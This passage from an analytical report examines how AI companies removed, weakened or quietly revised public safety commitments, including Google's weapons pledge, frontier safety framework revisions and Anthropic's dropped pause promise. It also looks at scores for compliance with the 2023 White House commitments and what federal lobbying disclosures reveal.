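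Google replaced the list with a promise of "responsible development and deployment" under "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The new principles still refer to international law and human rights, so they keep part of the list's fourth item. But the promise of human oversight concerns how Google works, and a company can keep it while building a weapon. EPIC, which had campaigned for stricter AI rules, called the decision a broken promise.

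When journalists asked about the change, a Google spokesperson sent them a blog post the company had published that day. The post argued that "democracies should lead in AI development", according to Love, Solon and Alba's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025). It did not mention the old promises, according to *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025), an Agence France-Presse report in The Star.

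Fortune ran the same news agency's story as *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), with the added phrase "just weeks into the Trump presidency". The order of events is correct, since the section was still online ten days after the inauguration. But that order does not establish the motive, and OpenAI had loosened its own rule on military use a year earlier, under President Biden.

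### OpenAI's military rule and mission statement

In January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with its products. The new version dropped an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but still prohibited customers from using the products to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission. The change softened the policy by narrowing the ban from a whole field to certain acts within it. OpenAI's defense of national security work confirmed that the edit changed the policy's substance as well as its wording.

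The change to OpenAI's mission wording, which appeared in a tax filing and not on the company's website, is weaker evidence. According to the news site Coinlive, OpenAI's non-profit had told the US tax authority that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", but its filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely". The new wording closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter, which gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI therefore seems to have replaced one existing mission statement with another, though an analyst who compared only the tax filings would think the wording was new.

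### How outsiders detect a removal

Finding a deleted passage requires an older copy of the page. To document Google's deleted pledge, Love and colleagues used screenshots, while GigaLaw's *Google Drops Pledge Against Using AI for Weapons Development, Surveillance* cites the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages.

A more systematic method is to save each page on a schedule. A program then removes the menus and layout, compares the text of two saved copies and marks every passage that appears in only one. Someone reads the marked passages and searches the rest of the site, in case the company has moved the missing text.

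The comparison places a removal between the last capture that contains the text and the first that lacks it. For Google, that range is at most five days, from 30 January to 4 February. Open Terms Archive saves 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day, which could narrow the range to about twelve hours. However, it started this collection in November 2025, after the removals at Google and Anthropic. Some of its captures have also stopped working, and it asks volunteers to help repair them.

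Missing captures widen the range of possible dates for a change. If a company restores a text before the next capture, the captures will not show that it was removed. The date of Anthropic's restoration is much less certain than that of Google's deletion, because the restoration could have happened at any time between early March and 28 August 2025.

The copy with the old promise about users' prompts might narrow that range, but its date is misleading. It is labeled "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", yet it mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025. It also refers to the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed that June, so the text probably dates from between February and June 2025. It includes the White House commitments, so Anthropic wrote it either shortly before they disappeared or after it had put them back. Anyone who trusted the label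 would date the text about three to six months too early. The time an archive saved a page is more reliable than the date printed on it.

Redesigns cause false alarms because the program marks almost everything as changed when a company rearranges a page, and a real deletion is easy to miss among the moved paragraphs. If the page moves to a new address, the old one may return an error, as if the company had deleted the whole text. A list that loads only when a reader clicks on it may be missing from the saved copy even though it is still on the live page. Even a genuine edit may mean little. Anthropic's earlier copy has a heading about "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", and by July 2026 the heading no longer included the words "insider threat". None of the six measures under the old heading dealt specifically with insiders, so the edit may be weak evidence of a retreat from the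 White House commitments, which include a programme against insider threats.

The number of known removals depends on how much a company publishes and how closely people watch it, as well as on how often it withdraws pledges. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dashboard called Watchtower that covers "the major AI companies". Sixteen companies eventually made the 2023 commitments, including Palantir, Salesforce and Adobe, and a watcher who does not save their pages will find no removals there. A company that never published its promises in one place also has no single list to delete. Anthropic was exposed partly because it had put 72 promises on one page.

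Companies can also change a policy without editing any page. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tests models for such changes. Its system, AI Watchman, repeatedly asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and records when they refuse to answer. It detected policy changes that the companies had not announced. The method suits rules about what a model may say, but it would not reveal whether Google had accepted a weapons contract.

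### What a deletion proves

A company can delete a page without withdrawing the promises on it if the page only copies commitments made elsewhere. Anthropic's list was a copy of commitments it had made to the White House, which published them, and the US National Archives still keeps the September 2023 text online. Removing the list therefore did not change what Anthropic had promised. Clark's reply and the restored list both support this reading.

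Google's principles page was different because it stated limits that Google had set for itself and claimed to follow. When a company replaces its principles, leaves out a pledge and does not reaffirm it when asked, the most reasonable conclusion is that it has withdrawn the pledge. Google's silence is stronger evidence of withdrawal than a topic missing from a policy filing, because journalists had asked about this text. Google could still turn down weapons work under an internal policy, but outsiders would have no promise to hold it to.

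A promise's deletion from a company's website is worth recording even if the promise survives. Voluntary promises carry no penalty for breaking them and depend on public pressure, and people can't press a company over a promise they can't find. But a deletion alone doesn't justify recording a withdrawal. An analyst who recorded one for Anthropic in March 2025 would have had to score the return of the list as a new commitment.

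A pledge can also expire while a company's website still lists it. In February 2024, technology companies signed the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, which covered only that year's elections. Just Security, a law and policy journal, later wrote of "the end of the Accord's time frame" and urged companies to make longer-lasting commitments. Anthropic's hub still named the accord in July 2026. The company also described its continuing work on elections there, so it may well be doing what the accord called for, but a count of the commitments on the page would include one that had expired.

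The White House commitments, which were to last until binding rules replaced them, could lapse in the same way, and no web page would have to change. The text does not specify whose rules count or who decides. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53, the California law on frontier models. A company could argue that this law had replaced its promise to publish safety information. The argument would be much weaker for the promises to mark AI-generated images and to reward people who report flaws, which SB 53 does not address.

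The Midas Project's dashboard tracks both changes to companies' policies and violations of them. The two need separate codes because a company can break a rule without softening the commitment on its website, and may keep following a rule after deleting it.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the fullest check on the companies' conduct. It covers all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. For example, they split the commitment on reporting flaws into two indicators, one for whether a company had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and one for whether its existing bug bounty programme included AI systems. A company scored one point for an indicator if its own public documents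 showed it had done what the excerpt described, and zero otherwise.

Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, which the study describes as substantial. But companies earned the point in just over half of cases, so two people guessing randomly at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The disagreements came largely from the vague wording of the commitments.

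It was also unclear which models to examine. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than the industry's frontier, while the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
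| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The companies' average score was 53%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined that September. The researchers suspected that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Some of the promises made little sense for companies that mostly did not develop their own models.

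Scores also varied between commitments. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but many got full marks only because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and half of the companies scored zero.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met two of the three indicators. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies. A zero is also least informative for this commitment, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences in public.

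Every company belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. They were also the only ones whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

The researchers did not use press reports, leaks or outside analyses, so the scores measure documentation as much as conduct. The companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, except under the commitment on public reports. A company's score could also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms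 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The companies that deleted text did not score worse on the White House commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places, and the other thirteen companies averaged less than 50%. This doesn't mean that companies that delete promises are more likely to keep them, because large labs publish more, which gives them more text to delete and gives scorers more evidence to credit. The scores also don't cover Google's pledge on weapons or OpenAI's rule on military use, since neither was among the commitments.

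The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, before the removals at Google and Anthropic, so the scores can't show whether either company behaved differently afterwards. A repeat of the study could, but it would have to account for how the deletions themselves affect the scores. The researchers noted that companies often retire documents from their websites, which makes evidence harder to find. A company that took down its description of a safety practice could lose a point while continuing the practice. To make such checks easier, the researchers recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done for each commitment, for example six months after making it.

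## Revisions of safety frameworks, counted commitment by commitment

The labs make their most detailed promises about their own conduct in safety frameworks, the policies in which a company explains how it will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. Companies usually number the versions and publish some account of what is new, so an outsider can check whether a revision weakened the policy and how much of the revision the company disclosed.

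*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts the changes to AI companies' safety frameworks commitment by commitment. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve AI developers' frameworks, along with each company's own description of its changes. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

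### What counts as a change

Zhu's unit is the commitment, a statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu looks for each commitment in the next version and records whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or relocated it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. New commitments count as additions. A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

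- scope, such as the models or risks covered
- the threshold or trigger for action
- the actor, for example an outside tester
- the strength of the obligation, as when "will" becomes "may"
- how much the company discloses, and to whom
- the consequence of a test result

Zhu then asks what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision. A change is *announced* if the reader would know that this commitment had moved in this direction. It is *partly announced* if the company named the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is *silent*. The silent revision rate has two forms:

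strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI, for example, published a beta version of its framework in December 2023 and version 2, with a twelve-item changelog, in April 2025. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partly announced and 10 silent. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, which gives (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 0.57. The lenient rate leaves them out and is 10 ÷ 42, or 0.24.

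OpenAI announced a change that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It did not announce another change, which concerned outside testing. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models, but version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. This change came a month after OpenAI left audits of AI models out of its White House submission.

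### What the count found

The table gives Zhu's results by the date of the newer version. "Weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments.

| Revision | Newer version | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Oct 2024 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Apr 2025 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
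| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Sep 2025 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| xAI, three revisions | Feb–Dec 2025 | 44 | 19 | 13 | 12 | – | – |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Feb 2026 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | Feb 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Apr 2026 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Apr 2026 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
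| xAI, one revision | Jun 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Jul 2026 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Across the eight revisions for which companies published an account, 64% of material changes counted as silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. xAI never published an account, so it has no rate. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%.

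Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict reading, 70% of these weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So companies were about as likely to give some hint of a weakening as of a strengthening, but were vaguer about weakenings.

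Even the strict gap is less certain than it looks, because Zhu's test treats every change as independent, although changes within one revision share the same writers and changelog. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, but for OpenAI the comparison rests on only two strengthenings.

Only the revisions completed before 2026 bear directly on the shift from 2023 to 2025. Their rate of silence was 60% on the strict count and 23% on the lenient one, and 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. For the later revisions, the figures are 67%, 35% and 72%. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to justify a material change to their framework within thirty days. Neither rate of silence fell afterwards, but this compares three revisions with five, from partly different companies.

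Of the 113 weakenings made before 2026, 47 came from Anthropic's October 2024 revision. The company published that revision before Trump won the election, so his victory cannot explain those 47 changes.

Zhu's share of weakenings leaves out 173 additions. If they are included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes, or 57% before 2026 and 41% after. Neither figure is clearly right, because a new promise can make a policy more demanding, but a company could also add ten that require little of it and remove one that would have delayed a product. Every commitment counts equally, so Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as much as the loss of a promise to pause training.

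### A lost number and a new tense

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a number and a range of dates from its threshold for models that could speed up AI research. The older framework defined the threshold as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and the new one defines it as "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The change makes it harder for an outsider to argue that a model has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind had announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, and Zhu coded the change as partly announced.

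The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and the new one covers only a model that "has been used" for it. A developer could test before release whether a model can be used this way, but the new threshold isn't met until it has been. This is a stronger reason to call the change material than the removal of "2x" from the same sentence, because Zhu's own rules treat anything after "e.g." as an illustration.

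Zhu also found nine framework files that companies had replaced under the same version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in its copy of 28 March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework's scope from models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones to models that "exceed" them. The silent revision rate excludes these replacements.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its ability to provide the safeguards.

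Anthropic weakened this promise in two stages. In version 2.0 (October 2024), it wrote that if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu coded this as a silent weakening. Anthropic said in its changelog that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and version 2.2 still included a promise to pause training in some circumstances. The October 2024 change therefore diluted the general promise, which Anthropic did not abandon until version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

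In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the changes. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political climate was "anti-regulatory". Third, the company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

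Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

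Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

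The new policy also requires Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports assess the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. The roadmap lists safety goals, which the company calls "not hard commitments" but will publicly grade itself on.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote to the earlier promise would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In their account, the main change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start from strict ones that it could relax if rivals did not match them. The company did not lower any protection already in place, but the commitment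 is still softer, because a promise to act unless an exception applies is more demanding than a promise to act only when a condition is met.

Anthropic disclosed version 3.0 less precisely than its smaller revisions. It published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for versions 2.2 and 3.1 through 3.4, but not for 3.0. Its changelog entry for 3.0 is two sentences long and links to the announcement. Even on the lenient reading, Anthropic did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

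### How reliable the coding is

Zhu wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and made the final decision on every disputed code. No other person coded the documents independently. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass with Zhu and repeated it three times. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments.

Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure of agreement between coders, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The two models scored at least 0.92 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material and on its direction. They scored 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for tentative conclusions. Almost all the disagreements were between "announced" and "partly announced".

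The end of Anthropic's promise to pause shows why it is hard to decide whether a change was announced. Zhu coded it as announced because the company wrote that it would adopt "more realistic unilateral commitments". But Anthropic's announcement does not contain the word "pause", and someone who read only that post might not realise that the promise had been dropped. A stricter coder could reasonably call the change partly announced.

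Such choices affect the lenient rate more than the strict rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. In the fifty-commitment sample, the two other models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The finding that companies left more than half of their changes at least partly unannounced therefore holds fairly well when the coder changes, but the 30% figure depends heavily on how the coder reads a vague changelog.

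The rate also depends on how finely a coder divides the text. If one line in a changelog covers a whole group of promises, a coder who splits the group into more commitments will count more silent changes. The strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate is 20% when the coder counts by document section.

Anthropic's two revisions account for 42% of the changes used to calculate the silence rates, so it matters whether a Claude model judges its maker's documents leniently. The results show no obvious favour. Weakenings made up 88% of Anthropic's changes to existing commitments, compared with 67% for the other companies, and its strict rate of 62% is close to their 66%. The coders could still miss the same things. A person or another company's model could check for this with little effort, since Zhu has released the sample and its instructions.

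The count also depends on which documents qualify as a company's account of a change. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define the ASL-4 safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3. The company's main version history did not flag the change, though a redline on the same page discussed it. In the March 2025 entry of the changelog reprinted in version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" a commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Zhu accepts anything the company published as an account, which is generous to companies because few readers open every document.

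Nobody has calculated the same rate for bank rules, privacy policies or industrial safety standards, so it is also impossible to say whether 64% is unusually high. Zhu's main results leave out the revisions for which Anthropic published a redline. One of these, in May 2025, openly excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The weakening share therefore omits this softening, although it falls within the period.

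### When loosening is learning

A company may weaken the wording of a commitment because it has found a better way to reach the same goal. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. A coder has to record this change as a weakening, even if the tests improved.

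Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0, defends the larger change in similar terms. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the revision was first of all about "learning from design flaws". Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company's judgements were unreasonable. He expects a company to assess risk more honestly when the answer does not trigger a penalty it considers senseless.

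He also argues that promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic built strong filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, largely because the policy required them. The policy's next level implied protecting the models from state-backed thieves. He thought this was impossible in the time available without something close to a pause, and staff did not pursue it with the same urgency.

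Karnofsky works for Anthropic, but part of his case persuaded outsiders. Williams and Freund were critical at first but concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave promises in place that the company would not follow. They still thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny, and that a Risk Report admitting a high risk will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would loosen their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

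Learning is a good explanation for why companies weakened some commitments, but it does not explain why they described those changes less precisely than the ones that strengthened commitments. A company that finds a flaw in its policy has good reason to say which promise it changed and why, as Anthropic did with its testing interval. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, but suggests that the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

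Karnofsky allowed that a unilateral pause might one day be right, and in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and might extend the delay in January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that the field had to slow down. The delay supports Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back without having promised to, though six weeks is far shorter than the pause he thought the old policy might require.

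## Lobbying disclosures

A company's letters and testimony show what it is willing to ask for in public, but its lobbyists mostly talk to officials in private. The main public record of those contacts in Washington is the quarterly LD-2 report required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. These reports are good evidence of how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their lobbying after 2023, but not of what the companies asked for.

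### What an LD-2 report contains

The Act defines a lobbyist as someone whom a client pays to contact senior federal officials or congressional staff more than once, and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying in any three-month period. Since January 2025, a company that employs lobbyists has had to register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter.

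The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains what the reports must include:

- the total the company spent on lobbying in the quarter or, for a lobbying firm, its income from the client, rounded to the nearest $10,000
- one or more codes for general issue areas, such as CPI for the computer industry
- the specific issues under each code, with the numbers of any bills
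- the chambers of Congress and federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted
- the lobbyists' names and, the first time someone lobbies for a client, any posts in Congress or senior posts in the executive branch that they held in the previous 20 years

Lobbying disclosures can also show where lobbyists previously worked in government. Anthropic (2026) listed three new lobbyists in its report for the first quarter of 2026. One had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had worked for a member of the House until January 2026.

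The disclosure form has no field for the side a company took, so companies on opposite sides of a bill can file identical entries. Companies also don't have to divide their spending between issues. Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in American politics, wrote on its forum that nobody can calculate an accurate figure for any single issue, because most reports list several issues and give one total (Bach, 2025, *Income vs Expenses*).

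The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks a sample of lobbying reports each year. In *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports, and that about 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' past posts. GAO checked the issue codes but did not list the written descriptions of specific issues among the key elements it tried to confirm. The law does not require GAO to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place.

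### Spending totals and why they conflict

The table gives federal lobbying totals for five companies. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, except Anthropic's for 2023, come from in-house reports, which companies file on their own lobbying.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2024 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 (Q4 only) | $1.76m | $2.99m | $340,000 | $1.0m | $1.2m |
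| Anthropic | $280,000 (outside firms) | $720,000 | $3.13m | $100,000 | $1.56m | Nearly $2m |
| Google | Over $10m | – | – | $3.1m | $2.9m | $3.57m |
| Meta | Over $10m | – | – | $7.6m | $7.1m | $5.99m |
| Microsoft | Over $10m | – | – | – | – | $2.69m |

OpenAI's yearly totals are sums of the quarterly figures in Ithildin's *OpenAI*, a page on an anonymous website that compiles public records. Together, they match the $5.01 million that the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, gives for 2023 to 2025. Anthropic's totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Legilist, a site that copies the official filings. For the three larger companies, the table uses press accounts that cover single quarters or give only a minimum for the year. The 2023 minimums are OpenSecrets figures from an article that a forum user, Espiritdescali, reposted.

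Some sources put OpenAI's 2023 lobbying spending at $260,000 and others at $380,000. The company had not registered to lobby by June 2023, according to Politico Pro's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (2023). Its first in-house lobbyist started on 3 October. Bloomberg Law reported that the law firm DLA Piper began lobbying for OpenAI the same month and that a second firm, Akin Gump, began on 21 November. OpenAI's own report for the fourth quarter lists $260,000.

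The higher figure comes from the Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, which says OpenAI spent that amount "in total" on its first lobbyist and on outside firms. The $120,000 difference is roughly what the two firms would have charged. DLA Piper charged $50,000 to $90,000 a quarter and Akin Gump charged $80,000, according to Ithildin, but Akin Gump worked for only part of the quarter. The Center for AI Policy probably added the amounts in the firms' reports to OpenAI's, which would count the same money twice because an in-house total must already include payments to outside firms. Auble also warned about this double counting.

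The error grows over time. Ithildin adds three firms' fees to OpenAI's in-house total for 2023 to 2025 and gets about $6.95 million, which is 39% too high. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, while the company reported $840,000. The difference is probably due to outside firms' fees again. The newspaper also reported a 511% rise "over the course of" Trump's second term, but measured it from the first quarter of 2024, when Biden was president. Anthropic's in-house figure rose by 133% from the first quarter of 2025 to the last.

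Amended reports can also lead to double counting. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and later corrected this to $920,000. Legilist shows both entries, so adding up every row gives $4.04 million for the year instead of $3.13 million.

For 2023 the outside firms' reports are the right ones to use for Anthropic, because its own registration did not take effect until March 2024. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* gives $280,000, using OpenSecrets data. The Examiner's figure of $210,000 for the year matches what Raw Story reported for the first nine months, so it probably leaves out the last quarter. (TechCrunch also reported that the number of companies lobbying on AI rose by 141%, from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024. The second number is 141% of the first, which is a rise of 41%.)

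The Center for AI Policy counted $19.5 million in lobbying spending by Microsoft for 2023 and 2024 together. It put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $1.13 million, but OpenAI reported $1.76 million. The Center seems to have stopped counting before the end of 2024, which would make its Microsoft figure too low as well.

The first-quarter columns allow a fairer comparison between large and small companies. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's first-quarter spending roughly tripled and Anthropic's rose almost sixteenfold, while Google's and Meta's fell slightly. OpenAI and Anthropic were building lobbying operations that Google and Meta had built years earlier, so part of the increase would probably have happened whoever was president and whatever policies the two labs wanted.

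The reports are also of limited use for comparison with 2023, because OpenAI's first registered lobbying came five months after Altman asked Congress for licensing in May of that year. OpenAI has no lobbying record from that spring that might show whether it was working for a licensing law or only recommending one at a hearing.

### Spending does not reveal a side

In 2025, Anthropic's lobbying spending rose most in the second quarter, from $360,000 to $920,000. Congress was then considering the moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed. OpenAI, which had asked the White House for preemption that March, increased its spending only from $560,000 to $620,000. The reports do not establish that Anthropic spent the extra money on the moratorium. Lobbying budgets are also not a reliable measure of hostility to regulation, because these figures would then imply that Anthropic had become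 more hostile than OpenAI, which contradicts the two companies' letters and filings.

Spending kept rising in 2026. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some of this had little to do with AI safety legislation. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) found military procurement and "acceptable use policy" among the topics in Anthropic's first-quarter report. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which had to take models offline and negotiate with the government. A company in that position would lobby more regardless of its views on licensing or preemption.

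### Reading the issue fields

The descriptions of specific issues in the reports come closest to a policy position, but companies vary widely in how much they disclose there. DLA Piper's first report for OpenAI mentioned proposals affecting the "safe development and deployment" of AI, according to *OpenAI registers to lobby* (2023).

ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from filings of 2023 and 2024:

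- the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act
- the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act
- the CREATE AI Act
- the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act

The lobbyists on that page worked for DLA Piper, so the list comes from the outside firm's reports, not OpenAI's own. According to Ithildin, OpenAI's in-house reports for 2024 also named bills, including the NO FAKES Act, on AI copies of people's likenesses, and, in the fourth quarter, the bill on deceptive AI in elections. Ithildin describes the second as lobbying on "AI safety", although the bill's title refers to elections, so bill numbers in reports need to be checked against the bills themselves.

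A year later, OpenAI named no bills in its *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the fourth quarter of 2025 and $890,000 of spending. The computer industry entry lists only "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The science entry replaces copyright with privacy, and the copyright entry lists only "Artificial intelligence, copyright". The company's four lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Labor departments.

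Readers learn little from a lobbying report that says only that an AI company lobbied on artificial intelligence. The official guidance requires a description that is "adequate, standing alone" to inform the public of the specific issues, and asks for the number of any bill involved. But the guidance does not have the force of law, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires bill numbers only "to the maximum extent practicable". If a quarterly report from OpenAI names no bill, either its lobbyists discussed no particular bill that quarter or the company disclosed less than the guidance asks for.

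OpenAI's move from naming bills to listing broad topics changed what it disclosed, but the company may still have lobbied on the bills it stopped naming. A coder should therefore record silence on those bills. OpenAI's entries remained broad in 2026. Its second-quarter report listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Axios.

Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 is far more detailed, but it is also easy to misread because it repeats entries. The company listed 16 items under the code for the computer industry and repeated them word for word under the code for science and technology. Eleven appear a third time under the defence code, including one on funding for the Census Bureau and the Food and Drug Administration. The same seven lobbyists appear under all three codes.

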